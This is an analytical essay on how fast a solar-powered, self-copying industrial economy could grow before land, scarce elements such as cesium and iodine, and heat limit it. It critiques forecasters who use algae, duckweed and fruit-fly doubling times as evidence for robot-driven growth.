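Once the sunlit area is full, output no longer depends on the embodied energy e. Halving e would halve the doubling time of a system that is still spreading, but it would not increase the output of a full one. The thin leaf and the perovskite film have similar payback times, so they could spread at similar speeds on empty ground, but a hectare covered with film delivers five to ten times as much energy as a hectare covered with leaves.

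Better collectors can still raise the output of a full system, but not by much. Replacing a 25 percent efficient film with one at the 43 percent limit for silicon–perovskite cells would add less than one doubling, and reaching the 66 percent limit for the most elaborate designs would add only 1.4 doublings. An economy could also produce more from each joule, but its power supply would have stopped growing exponentially.

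### The living world at its ceiling

Plants and algae long ago spread over most of the surface that suits them, so they are an example of a solar-powered system with little room left to expand. Ringsmuth (2013) estimated in *Multiscale analysis and optimisation of photosynthetic solar energy systems* that they store 4.4 × 10²¹ joules a year in new biomass, after subtracting the energy they use in respiration. That is an average power of about 140 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts), or 0.15 percent of the sunlight that reaches the surface. Land and water contribute about half each.

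A newer estimate for land is higher. Kleidon (2022), in *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?*, calculated that land plants store 224 TW as sugar and, assuming that respiration uses half, keep 112 TW. Adding Ringsmuth's figure for water gives about 185 TW, or 0.2 percent of sunlight. This total is probably too high, because plants in Kleidon's model take up 177 billion tonnes of carbon a year, while estimates based on observations give about 120 billion. The range of 140 to 185 TW is eight to ten times the 18 TW of primary energy that people use.

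Output per square metre varies widely. The table's averages for living things are older figures that Ringsmuth cites, and they imply a slightly lower world total than his own.

| Surface | Yearly average (W per m²) |
|---|---|
| Ocean | 0.13 |
| Boreal forest | 0.2 |
| Cropland | 0.4 |
| All ice-free land | 0.45 |
| Temperate forest | 0.5 |
| Tropical forest | 1.3 |
| *Echinochloa polystachya*, the record Amazon grass | 5.0 |
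| Solar panel, 20% of average sunlight | 34 |

The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2020) lists the main reasons for the low averages. About a third of the land is desert, and much of the rest is too dry or too cold for part of the year. Most of the ocean lacks nutrients, so its output per square metre is about a third of the land's.

Water matters so much because leaves lose water vapour through the same pores that take in carbon dioxide. Plants lose about a kilogram of water for every 2 grams of carbon they gain. In *What limits photosynthesis?* (2020), Kleidon argues that this gas exchange limits photosynthesis on land. Sunlight warms the ground, and the air above it rises and mixes, carrying water vapour away and bringing carbon dioxide to the leaves. Stronger updraughts also cool the ground, which weakens the force that drives them, so the exchange has a maximum rate. Kleidon calculated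 that maximum from sunlight, limited evaporation to what rainfall could supply, and used the result to estimate photosynthesis.

The predictions explained 66 percent of the variation in photosynthesis across a satellite-based map of the world's land. The median efficiency on that map was 0.77 percent of absorbed sunlight. Efficiency in Kleidon's later model reaches 3 percent in humid regions and falls to zero in deserts.

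This account is compatible with slow chemistry limiting leaves in bright light. A leaf with half-closed pores has less carbon dioxide inside, so Rubisco reaches its maximum rate in dimmer light. Photosynthesis and evaporation would also rise and fall together if both just depended on leaf area, so the match between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Whatever the cause, a solar panel needs neither water nor carbon dioxide to make electricity, and it works best in deserts, where plants grow poorly.

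Plants can slightly raise the limit on their own production. Kleidon estimates that deep roots, which store rain for the dry season, add about 12 percent to production on land. The limit also seems to be rising slowly. *Minimal impact of recent decline in C4 vegetation abundance* estimates that annual carbon uptake by land plants rose by 16.5 billion tonnes between 1982 and 2016, as gains by C3 plants outweighed losses by C4 plants. That increase is equivalent to about 20 TW before respiration, more than all human energy use. But uptake grew only about 0.4 percent a year, a rate that would take nearly two centuries to double it, while some algae can double in hours.

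### About eight doublings left on land

Solar panels start much further below their limit. The film delivers 40 W per square metre at a sunny site, so covering all land with it would yield about 6,000 TW. That is 333 times today's 18 TW, or 8.4 doublings.

| Power | Doublings from 18 TW | Area | Time at a 16-day doubling | Time at a 1.4-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TW | 2.5 | 1.7% of land | 40 days | 3.5 years |
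| 1,000 TW | 5.8 | 17% of land | 93 days | 8.1 years |
| 6,000 TW | 8.4 | All land | 134 days | 11.7 years |
| 17,000 TW | 9.9 | All land and ocean | 158 days | 13.8 years |

The 16-day column is for the film system with batteries and a 1,000 km line. The 1.4-year column is for the American economy running on today's solar farms. Both columns count time from the point when solar power already supplies 18 TW. Starting from 1 TW would add about four doublings, which take 67 days at the faster pace and nearly six years at the slower one.

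The number of doublings depends little on the assumptions. Most land gets less than 200 W of sunlight per square metre, and at the global average of 170 W the total would be about 5,000 TW. Losses in batteries and long power lines would take about a third of that. Together these corrections remove less than one doubling. Covering the oceans too would add just under two doublings, but they are harder to use. Operators have put floating panels on reservoirs and near sheltered coasts, and Reflective Disequilibrium cites an estimate that the inland systems cost at least 10 to 15 percent more than panels on land. The open ocean has rougher water and is far from factories.

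Some published estimates of the area needed for solar power are too small. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which discusses how AI could speed up industrial growth, states that sunlight on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times today's energy use. This assumes 500 W per square metre and no conversion losses. At 170 W per square metre and 20 percent efficiency, supplying that much energy (1,800 TW) would take about 53 million square kilometres, which is 15 percent of the oceans or more than a third of all land.

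Exponential growth also leaves most of the building until the end. In the last doubling, robots would have to cover about 75 million square kilometres, an area larger than Europe and Asia combined, in 16 days. If installing 18 TW in that time takes 27 million robots, as estimated earlier, the last doubling would take about 4.5 billion. Growth would probably slow well before then, as the best sites filled up and new panels had to go in cloudier places farther from the factories.

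### Elements that run short

Several elements would become scarce before the land did. The table compares the amounts of each that the film system needs, including its batteries and power line, with world reserves, which are the deposits that are profitable to mine today. The last column divides the reserves by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | Main use | Needed for 18 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out |
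|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | Perovskite | 0.06 | 0.19 at most | about 60 TW |
| Iodine | Perovskite | 1.6 | 6.3 | about 70 TW |
| Tin | Perovskite and contacts | 0.22 | 6.0 | about 500 TW |
| Nickel | Batteries | 4.7 | 140 | about 540 TW |
| Copper | Cables and converters | 15.9 | 980 | about 1,100 TW |
| Lead | Perovskite | 1.1 | 95 | about 1,600 TW |
| Iron | Towers and batteries | 495 | 87,000 | about 3,200 TW |

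Cesium and iodine reserves would run out before the system reached four times today's energy use, a level it would reach in about a month if it doubled every 16 days. Cesium is probably easier to avoid than iodine, because only the perovskite layers use it and other recipes should work without it.

Iodine is harder to replace, but seawater contains about 90 billion tonnes of it, far more than the 540 million tonnes that 6,000 TW would need. Each tonne of seawater holds only 0.06 grams, however, so it takes 40 tonnes to supply the roughly 2.4 grams in a square metre of film. Lifting that much water by one metre takes 0.4 MJ, a tenth of the energy used to make the film, so an extraction plant would have to rely on currents or tides to move most of the water.

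Silicon cells need neither cesium nor iodine, but making a square metre of today's silicon panel, from refining the silicon to assembly, takes about 200 MJ of electricity. A panel with the same output as the film would take 58 days to generate that much, so a system that switched to silicon could no longer double every two weeks unless manufacturers made the silicon layer much thinner.

Copper lasts longer in the film system because the system uses so little of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives 5.5 tonnes per megawatt for an ordinary solar plant. If that refers to rated capacity, today's reserves would support plants delivering only about 30 TW on average. The film system could reach 1,100 TW with the same amount of copper. Covering all land with it would take 5.3 billion tonnes, close to the paper's total of 6.6 billion for known and undiscovered deposits. Aluminium could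 replace much of the copper, as it already does in long power lines, although cables and windings would be bulkier.

Reserves can grow, because higher prices and better methods turn poorer rock into usable ore. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* finds few cases in history where people used up a valuable mineral. But that record comes from industries that had decades to find new deposits, and a system that doubled every 16 days would have weeks.

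### Farmland, wild land and heat

Panels could cover deserts before competing with plants for land. If a third of the land is desert, film on all of it would deliver about 2,000 TW, or nearly seven doublings from today. The true figure is lower, because that third probably includes polar deserts with little winter sun. But 1,000 TW would take only half the desert, so most of the growth could happen before panels reached fertile ground.

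After that, the economic pressure to convert farmland would be strong. Average cropland stores 0.4 W per square metre, and a panel delivers about 85 times as much. Demand for food would protect some fields, but the market would not protect wild land in the same way. Farming and grazing already occupy 38 percent of ice-free land, by Ringsmuth's figures. Kleidon estimates that cropland and pasture account for 31 TW, or 28 percent, of the land's net production.

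Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, argues that industry cannot grow even tenfold on the Earth's surface without great harm to ecosystems, and that covering the globe with solar cells would drive most plants and animals to extinction. The extinction claim is hard to dispute, since plants under the panels would lose their light. Whether tenfold growth would do great harm depends on where the industry goes. Supplying ten times today's energy use would take solar film on about 3 percent of the land, though mines, factories and waste would add to the damage.

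A small area of solar panels could increase plant growth by desalinating seawater to irrigate dry land. Kleidon calculates that 177,000 square kilometres of panels could desalinate as much water as now runs off the continents. Putting that much water on dry land would raise plant production there by about 36 TW, or 32 percent. The area does not include the panels needed to pump the water inland. The water would come from the sea because taking the runoff from rivers would destroy the life in them.

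Panels also change the climate, because they absorb more sunlight than some of the surfaces they cover. According to Reflective Disequilibrium, they are about as dark as the Earth's average surface but much darker than snow and ice. They are also darker than bright desert sand, which reflects roughly 35 percent of sunlight, compared with about 10 percent for a panel, so each square metre of panel at a sunny desert site absorbs an extra 50 W. The 25 million square kilometres needed for 1,000 TW are 5 percent of the Earth's surface, so the extra heating would average about 2.5 W per square metre over the whole planet, compared with about 4 W from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The real effect would be somewhat smaller, because the air and clouds already absorb part of the light that sand reflects. Whitening other surfaces could offset the remaining heating.

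Switching to nuclear power would not remove the ceiling, because all its heat would add to the heat the Earth already gets from the sun. Fusion plants releasing 6,000 TW would add about 12 W per square metre of the Earth's surface, three times as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the Earth would warm by about 25 °C if fusion produced half as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight.

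### Upkeep at the ceiling

A system that has stopped growing still has to replace collectors that wear out. If a collector has a payback time T and lasts for a time L, replacing it takes a share T / L of its output. The film system, with a payback time of 10.4 days and a life of one year, would spend 2.8 percent of its output on replacement. Replacing its factories every year as well would raise this to 3.0 percent.

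This share is the inverse of the energy return on investment, which is the right measure for a system that has stopped growing.

| Collector | Payback time | Lifetime | Share of output spent on replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film system with batteries and 1,000 km line | 10.4 days | 1 year | 3% |
| Same system, but film lasts 30 days | 10.4 days | 30 days (film) | 8% |
| Same system, but film lasts 3 days | 10.4 days | 3 days (film) | 62% |
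| Today's solar farms, delivered electricity | 1.57 years | 30 years (assumed) | 5% |
| Duckweed frond | 2 days | 30 days | 7% |
| Slowest conifer needles | up to 400 days | over 1,000 days | up to 40% |

Once the sunlit area is full, heavy silicon panels and thin film perform almost equally well, although silicon systems double in years and thin-film systems in weeks. It is then worth putting more resources into durability again.

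The end of growth would also leave most factories without work. A system that doubles every 16 days adds about 4.3 percent to its collectors each day, while replacing equipment that lasts one year takes 0.27 percent a day. About 6 percent of the factories could make the replacements, and the rest would have to make something else or stand idle.

Materials would be a bigger problem than energy. Equipment that lasts a year has to be recycled every year. At 6,000 TW, losing just 1 percent of the iodine each time would use up 5.4 million tonnes a year, nearly all of today's reserves.

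Plants use a far larger share of their energy for upkeep. Respiration takes about half of their sugar, and in a mature forest that has stopped gaining mass, the other half replaces leaves, roots and wood that die or that animals eat, leaving nothing for growth. The 3 percent for the film system is a narrower measure, since it leaves out the robots, computers and buildings that use the electricity. Even so, an industrial system that had filled its sunlit area could put most of its power to other uses.

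### More area in space

Once the Earth's surface is full, more collectors can only go in space. Sunlight in space at the Earth's distance from the Sun is about 1,360 W per square metre and doesn't stop at night, so a square metre there collects nearly seven times as much as one at a sunny site on the ground. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that capturing 0.1 percent of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of it into useful work would supply over a billion times today's energy use. That is about 31 doublings from today, 23 more than the land allows.

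The most detailed example of such growth is for Ceres, a dwarf planet in the asteroid belt. Janhunen (2020), in *Terraforming the dwarf planet*, considered a power system that starts at one kilowatt and grows to a terawatt using material from Ceres. That takes 30 doublings, or ten years at an assumed four months each. Gravity on Ceres is so weak that lifting a kilogram to orbit on a cable takes only 54 kilojoules, a small fraction of the energy needed to manufacture anything from it. Mirrors would make up for the weaker sunlight there.

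Janhunen assumes that the doubling time equals the payback time. Under the payback formula, collectors alone could double faster than that. But he leaves out the energy for factories and the delays in building them, which could easily make the actual doubling time longer than the payback time. He also considers only physical limits and expects a real project to take longer, perhaps much longer.

Even at Ceres, area eventually limits growth. Once the power system is ready, each settlement's solar panels would take another 12 years to supply the energy to build its habitats. Lifting the material also takes power, and Janhunen's largest lifting system would get 4.8 TW from panels with an area equal to a fifth of Ceres's surface. This system could lift enough material each year to house 280 million more people, so a settlement for 100 billion would take 360 years.

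Metzger proposes starting on the Moon, with robots that expand a small industry using local rock and ice. In an earlier model he describes, 12 tonnes of equipment landed over a few decades could grow into 150 tonnes of factories, and 42 tonnes could grow into as much as 100,000 tonnes. He calls the model simplistic, and it was meant only to show that the idea could work. His main argument for leaving Earth is that space has room that living things don't need.

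## What forecasters infer from algae and duckweed

Several forecasters cite living things as evidence of how fast machines that build machines could multiply while empty land remains. Some organisms double in days or less on sunlight alone, so sunlight doesn't prevent a self-copying system from doubling that fast. The forecasters conclude that an economy run by robots could approach the same speed. Algae and duckweed are good evidence for the claim about sunlight, but much weaker evidence for the claim about an economy, which has to make many things that no organism makes.

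### The organisms in the forecasts

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides future industrial growth into three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers. Then robots do all the physical work, including building more robots. Finally, tiny machines build things at the scale of molecules. Forethought's later podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* lists this last stage as "atomically precise manufacturing".

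Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots would at first double about once a year. In 2022, American manufacturing's output was worth a little under half the value of its factories and machines, so factories that made only factories would take about two years to copy themselves. Running them day and night under better management could halve that time. A second estimate starts from a $100,000 robot that does six times the work of someone earning $40,000 a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but new factories would also need to be built quickly, which lengthens the estimate to about a year.

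Davidson and Hadshar turn to biology only when they ask how fast robots could ever double. They set bacteria aside as too simple to build complex machines and look instead at fast-breeding animals with brains. At 29 °C a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling every 1.2 days. Because flies are weak and not very intelligent, they add rats, which double in about six weeks, as a more cautious guide. They conclude that "days or weeks" is a reasonable limit on how fast robots could double.

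In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the same flies, along with duckweed and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, as a "proof of concept" for very fast peak growth. They don't confidently predict that an economy would grow this fast, since economies, unlike flies, are subject to property law and planning rules.

The third example comes from a website that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. The site's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes algae as "solar-powered, self-replicating factories" and the protein-building ribosome as biology's nearest thing to a universal factory.

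| Work | Organism | Doubling time cited | Energy source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Industrial Explosion* | Fruit flies | Days | Food |
| *The Industrial Explosion* | Rats | About 6 weeks | Food |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Fruit flies | Under a week | Food |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Duckweed | Under 48 hours | Sunlight |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | *Vibrio natriegens* | Under 10 minutes | Food |
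| If Anyone Builds It | Algae | Under a day | Sunlight |

### Doubling times that leave out the sunlight

Flies and rats eat biomass that plants have already made. Their doubling times show how quickly an animal can turn food into more animals, but don't include the time and land needed to grow that food. The same is true of the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, which lives on ready-made nutrients.

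A simple model shows how much this matters. Imagine a closed system in which flies eat duckweed, and both must grow at the same rate g. Let μ be the duckweed's growth rate when nothing eats it, R the mass of flies per gram of duckweed, and c the share of their food that flies turn into new flies. Each day a gram of duckweed produces μ grams. Of this, g grams must remain as new duckweed, and the flies must eat g × R / c grams to grow at the same rate. So

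g = μ / (1 + R / c)

Suppose that uneaten duckweed doubles in 2 days and flies turn a fifth of their food into new flies. If the flies weigh a tenth as much as the duckweed, the system doubles in 3 days. If they weigh as much as the duckweed, it takes 12 days. As long as the flies can breed faster than the system grows, their breeding speed doesn't affect the doubling time, because the food supply limits growth. In an economy, solar panels take the place of the duckweed, and robots and factories take the place of the flies.

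One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* proposed growing robots from engineered insects. A thousand 1-milligram "flies" that doubled every two days could reach the mass of 10 billion 100-kilogram robots in 100 days, then merge into larger bodies. The arithmetic is right, but the proposal leaves out the feed. If flies are 30 percent dry matter and turn a fifth of their food energy into body mass, the last doubling alone would take 15 million trillion joules of food, about half of what all the world's plants and algae store in two days. Stored crops could supply some of it, but the insects could not keep doubling at that pace for even a few more days.

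One of the post's authors also objected that metamorphosis rebuilds a single animal rather than combining millions of them, that larger and more complex animals take longer to reproduce, and that nobody knows how such creatures would take instructions.

Only duckweed and algae, then, are evidence about how fast a solar-powered system can double. Their doubling times of a day or two were measured in uncrowded, well-fed cultures. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a future industry would escape the competition, predators, disease and scarce fuel that hold back wild populations. That is a good reason to compare industry with laboratory cultures instead of wild populations, but not to expect it to grow faster than the cultures, which already escape the same pressures. It is also doubtful that a solar-powered industry would escape scarce fuel, since it would run short of sunlight once it had covered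 the available ground.

### The payback objection

Another reader of *The Industrial Explosion* argued that solar power makes doubling in days or weeks impossible, because a factory that copies itself must also make the solar panels for its copy. The reader called the energy payback times of one to four years in the 2015 meta-analysis a "hard limit" on the doubling time, and also cited a Brazilian study that found a payback time of about half a year for wind turbines. Chip factories and aluminium smelters can't tolerate long shutdowns, so the system would also need storage. With storage and the factories themselves included, the reader expected a doubling to take years.

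The objector slightly misused energy payback time, because collectors that generate as much energy in a year as it took to make them can double in about eight months. But the objector was roughly right about present technology, since an American economy running on today's solar farms would take about 1.4 years to double even if it reinvested everything.

A different reader replied that no physical law requires a payback time of a year, because duckweed and similar plants double in a day or two, so the objection applied to current panels but not to the limits of technology. The objector mostly agreed. Since efficiency can't rise much further, the remaining way to shorten the payback time is to make each panel with less energy. The objector expected fragility to limit those savings, because a useful panel has to survive a windstorm. The perovskite film partly avoids this problem by lying flat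 on the ground.

Duckweed is good evidence against the claim that sunlight itself imposes a delay of a year. It doesn't show that engineers can build a collector that takes as little energy to make. The calculations for the film are better evidence for that, because they count the energy in actual materials.

### Materials from water and materials from rock

In a separate discussion below the same post, a reader argued that living things grow fast mainly because their materials take little energy to obtain. Animals eat compounds that other organisms have already made, which the reader compared to finding machine parts left by an ancient civilisation. One of the authors replied that duckweed makes its own food by photosynthesis and still doubles quickly.

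The reader replied that duckweed is an unusually easy case, because it gets its materials from air and water, has no wood to maintain and doesn't need to reproduce sexually. The reader added that ready-made biomass takes a few megajoules per kilogram to use as raw material, while gases and dissolved substances take tens and solid rock takes considerably more.

The reader also estimated that present-day industry uses roughly 100 MJ to make a kilogram of equipment, which then handles 1 to 10 W. Dividing the energy by the power gives the time a kilogram would take to process enough energy to make another. The same calculation for a thin leaf and for the perovskite film shows the source of the difference.

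| System | Energy to make 1 kg | Power per kg | Time to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day equipment, reader's estimate | about 100 MJ | 1–10 W | 4 months to 3 years |
| Thin leaf at a sunny site | 21 MJ | 80–160 W | 1.5–3 days |
| Perovskite film at a sunny site | 41 MJ | 400 W | 1.2 days |

Per kilogram, the leaf takes about a fifth as much energy to make as the equipment but handles 8 to 160 times as much power. The lower energy needed to make its materials therefore explains only a small part of its advantage. Most of the advantage comes from being thin, which engineers can also achieve. The reader accepted this point for solar panels, noting that thin films would greatly shorten their payback time.

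The argument about rock applies better to the other equipment a solar-powered system needs than to the panels. Wires, motors, furnaces and machine tools need metal, and they can't all be a tenth of a millimetre thick. In the film system with batteries and a 1,000 km power line, the film accounts for only 17 percent of the embodied energy, and duckweed has no equivalent of the parts that account for the rest.

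### What an economy has to do besides grow

The designer of the film system accepts that the fastest algae double in a few hours, but argues that nothing like them could power a real economy because algae don't generate electricity, keep a stable shape at large scale or carry energy over long distances.

The claim is a little too strong as a matter of physics, because an economy could burn algae in power stations, but the calculation supports it in practice. The Arizona ponds produced 31.2 grams of algae per square metre per day in summer. At 23 kilojoules per gram, a power station with an efficiency of 40 percent would turn this into 0.29 MJ of electricity per square metre per day. A plastic pond liner 1 millimetre thick weighs just under a kilogram per square metre and takes about 27 MJ to make, using the film design's figure for polyethylene. Although the algae double in a day, the pond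 would need about three months to generate as much energy as it took to make the liner, without counting the pumps, the harvesting equipment or the power station.

Making a wide range of products is a harder problem. Duckweed makes only more duckweed, although ribosomes can make a vast variety of proteins, and If Anyone Builds It points out that proteins can build other materials, such as bone and wood. But no organism makes copper cable or steel beams, or draws a wire through a die. Davidson and Hadshar note a related problem, which is that people can program a computer chip but have no "fruit-fly-readable code" that would direct a fly's brain to do a new job. They suggest that fast-copying machines could still be useful if they had built-in instincts to stop copying themselves and start building more complex machines, or if they took instructions from AI systems.

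Existing industry is also very heavy. According to the reader who raised the point about rock, everything humans have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. If making it took only 1 MJ per kilogram, roughly the figure for concrete, then doubling it every two days, the rate at which duckweed doubles, would take about 4,400 TW. That is nearly three-quarters of what the film could deliver from all the land on Earth. A fast-growing economy would therefore have to start small and light, and copy mostly energy collectors and the machines that make them, leaving roads and buildings for later.

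Molecular machines might avoid some of these burdens. The designer of the film system argues that they would still need batteries and power lines if they stored energy overnight and sent it across a country, which would keep their doubling time in the range of weeks. If they did all their work where they collected the light, the thickness of the collector would limit how fast they could double, and the designer can't rule out doubling in several days.

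*If Anyone Builds It* goes further, citing *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book by the engineer Eric Drexler, on tiny factories that could copy themselves every hour. It adds that some organisms copy themselves even faster. But those organisms live on food, and no known photosynthetic cell doubles in an hour.

A replicator could collect enough solar energy to double in an hour if it were thin enough. Making solid carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 MJ per kilogram, the energy that carbon releases when it burns. With average sunlight of 200 W per square metre and an efficiency of 25 percent, the replicator would have to weigh less than about 8 grams per square metre. That is a layer of diamond about 2 micrometres thick, a plausible size for microscopic machines. Each square metre would also need the carbon dioxide from nearly 40 cubic metres of air every hour, which wind could supply.

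The calculation shows that the energy would suffice, but not that anyone could build such a machine or that its parts could work fast enough. If Anyone Builds It also reports an estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that microscopic machines living on sunlight and air could block out the sky in less than three days. Growth on sunlight would stop at that point, for the same reason it stops in a crowded pond.

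### Does biology set a limit on speed?

Davidson and Hadshar originally called days or weeks an "upper bound" on how fast robots could double. One reader objected that it should be a lower bound on the achievable speed, because evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design and nobody would treat a cheetah's speed as a limit on a robot's. One of the authors agreed that "upper bound" was wrong but added that biological doubling times could mislead in either direction. Engineers might outdo evolution, but fruit flies might also be too limited to rebuild an economy, in which case a system that could do so would be unable to match their speed.

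*If Anyone Builds It* gives several reasons why evolution falls short. Evolution can only modify existing designs in small steps, each of which has to be useful. It is also slow. A mutation that increases reproduction by 3 percent, a large benefit, takes on average 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Proteins hold their shape mainly through weak forces, probably because random mutations would have had a harder time improving strongly bonded structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that evolution can't accept a large disadvantage now to build infrastructure that would let later generations multiply faster.

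Solar panels already convert sunlight more efficiently than photosynthesis does, but whether engineered systems can also copy themselves faster than living things is less clear. Duckweed that doubles faster covers a pond before its rivals do, so natural selection has probably strongly favored fast doubling. Some of the remaining slowness may come from proteins and photosynthesis, which engineers could replace, and some may come from gathering and arranging atoms, which any self-copying system must do.

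The disagreement mostly disappears once the question specifies what kind of system has to double. Duckweed and algae show that a solar-powered system that copies itself can double at least as fast as they do, and a better design may be faster. No organism can also produce everything an industrial economy needs, so biology provides neither an example of such a system doubling in days nor proof that it's impossible. Rats and flies don't help, because they don't collect their own energy or make tools.

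The maximum growth rate has to be calculated from physics and engineering, using the energy needed to make materials, the thickness of the collectors and the time needed to build factories. Those calculations currently give the film-based power system a doubling time of 9 to 23 days, assuming no transport delays. That is slower than duckweed, although the film alone could match it.

### From possibility to forecast

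Forecasters base their predictions mostly on evidence other than organisms' doubling times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from the one to three years that companies take to build a power plant or high-tech factory. In its example, automated factories could copy themselves in two years and three-quarters of them would be building more factories at any time, so the stock would double about every two and a half years. In a separate calculation, a $100,000 robot doing the work of five people paid $50,000 each could pay for itself in under six months. Forecasters use biology only to suggest that growth could later become much faster.

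Industries usually get cheaper as they produce more, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times for each halving of the doubling time. They calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots using 100 W each. That is a billion times the 100,000 humanoid robots they estimate companies have built so far, so reaching it would take about 30 doublings. Starting from one year, the doubling time would fall to a few days in their cautious case and a few hours in their middle case. In their most aggressive case it would fall below a second, which is absurd. They use the result to argue that robots would have time to start doubling as fast as flies and rats before they filled the Earth.

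The calculation's weakness, which Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge, is that it covers only robots. Steelworks and power plants already exist on a huge scale and have far fewer doublings ahead of them. Starting from today's energy use, power from solar film on all the land would allow only about 8.4 doublings. If this equipment also started with a doubling time of one year, and that time halved after every three doublings, it would fall to about seven weeks. If it halved after every doubling, it would fall to about a day, and if it halved after every five, to nearly four months. Heavy industry could therefore reach the energy limit while still growing far more slowly than duckweed.

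Duckweed also puts nearly all its energy into making more duckweed. A co-author of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that people consume about 80 percent of today's output and reinvest only 20 percent, which would make doublings take five times as long as the post estimates. The film system would slow down less, because a system that grows more slowly needs fewer new factories. With batteries and a 1,000 km line but no construction delays, reinvesting only a fifth of its output would raise its doubling time from 13 days to about 44.

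Lead times are harder to get around. A sceptical reader noted that a new mine takes 2.6 years on average to build and bring into production, after more than a decade of exploration and nearly two years of planning. One of the authors replied that robots could still double every year if the economy built eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle. That works for yearly doubling, but an economy that doubled every month would grow more than two billion times larger in 2.6 years, so mines ordered at the start would meet a negligible share of its needs by the time they opened.

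An industry could grow nearly as fast as duckweed only if it also built its mines and factories in days or weeks. The film design assumes that robots can do this, taking two to five weeks per factory. Duckweed's growth is not evidence for that assumption, because duckweed doesn't need mines.
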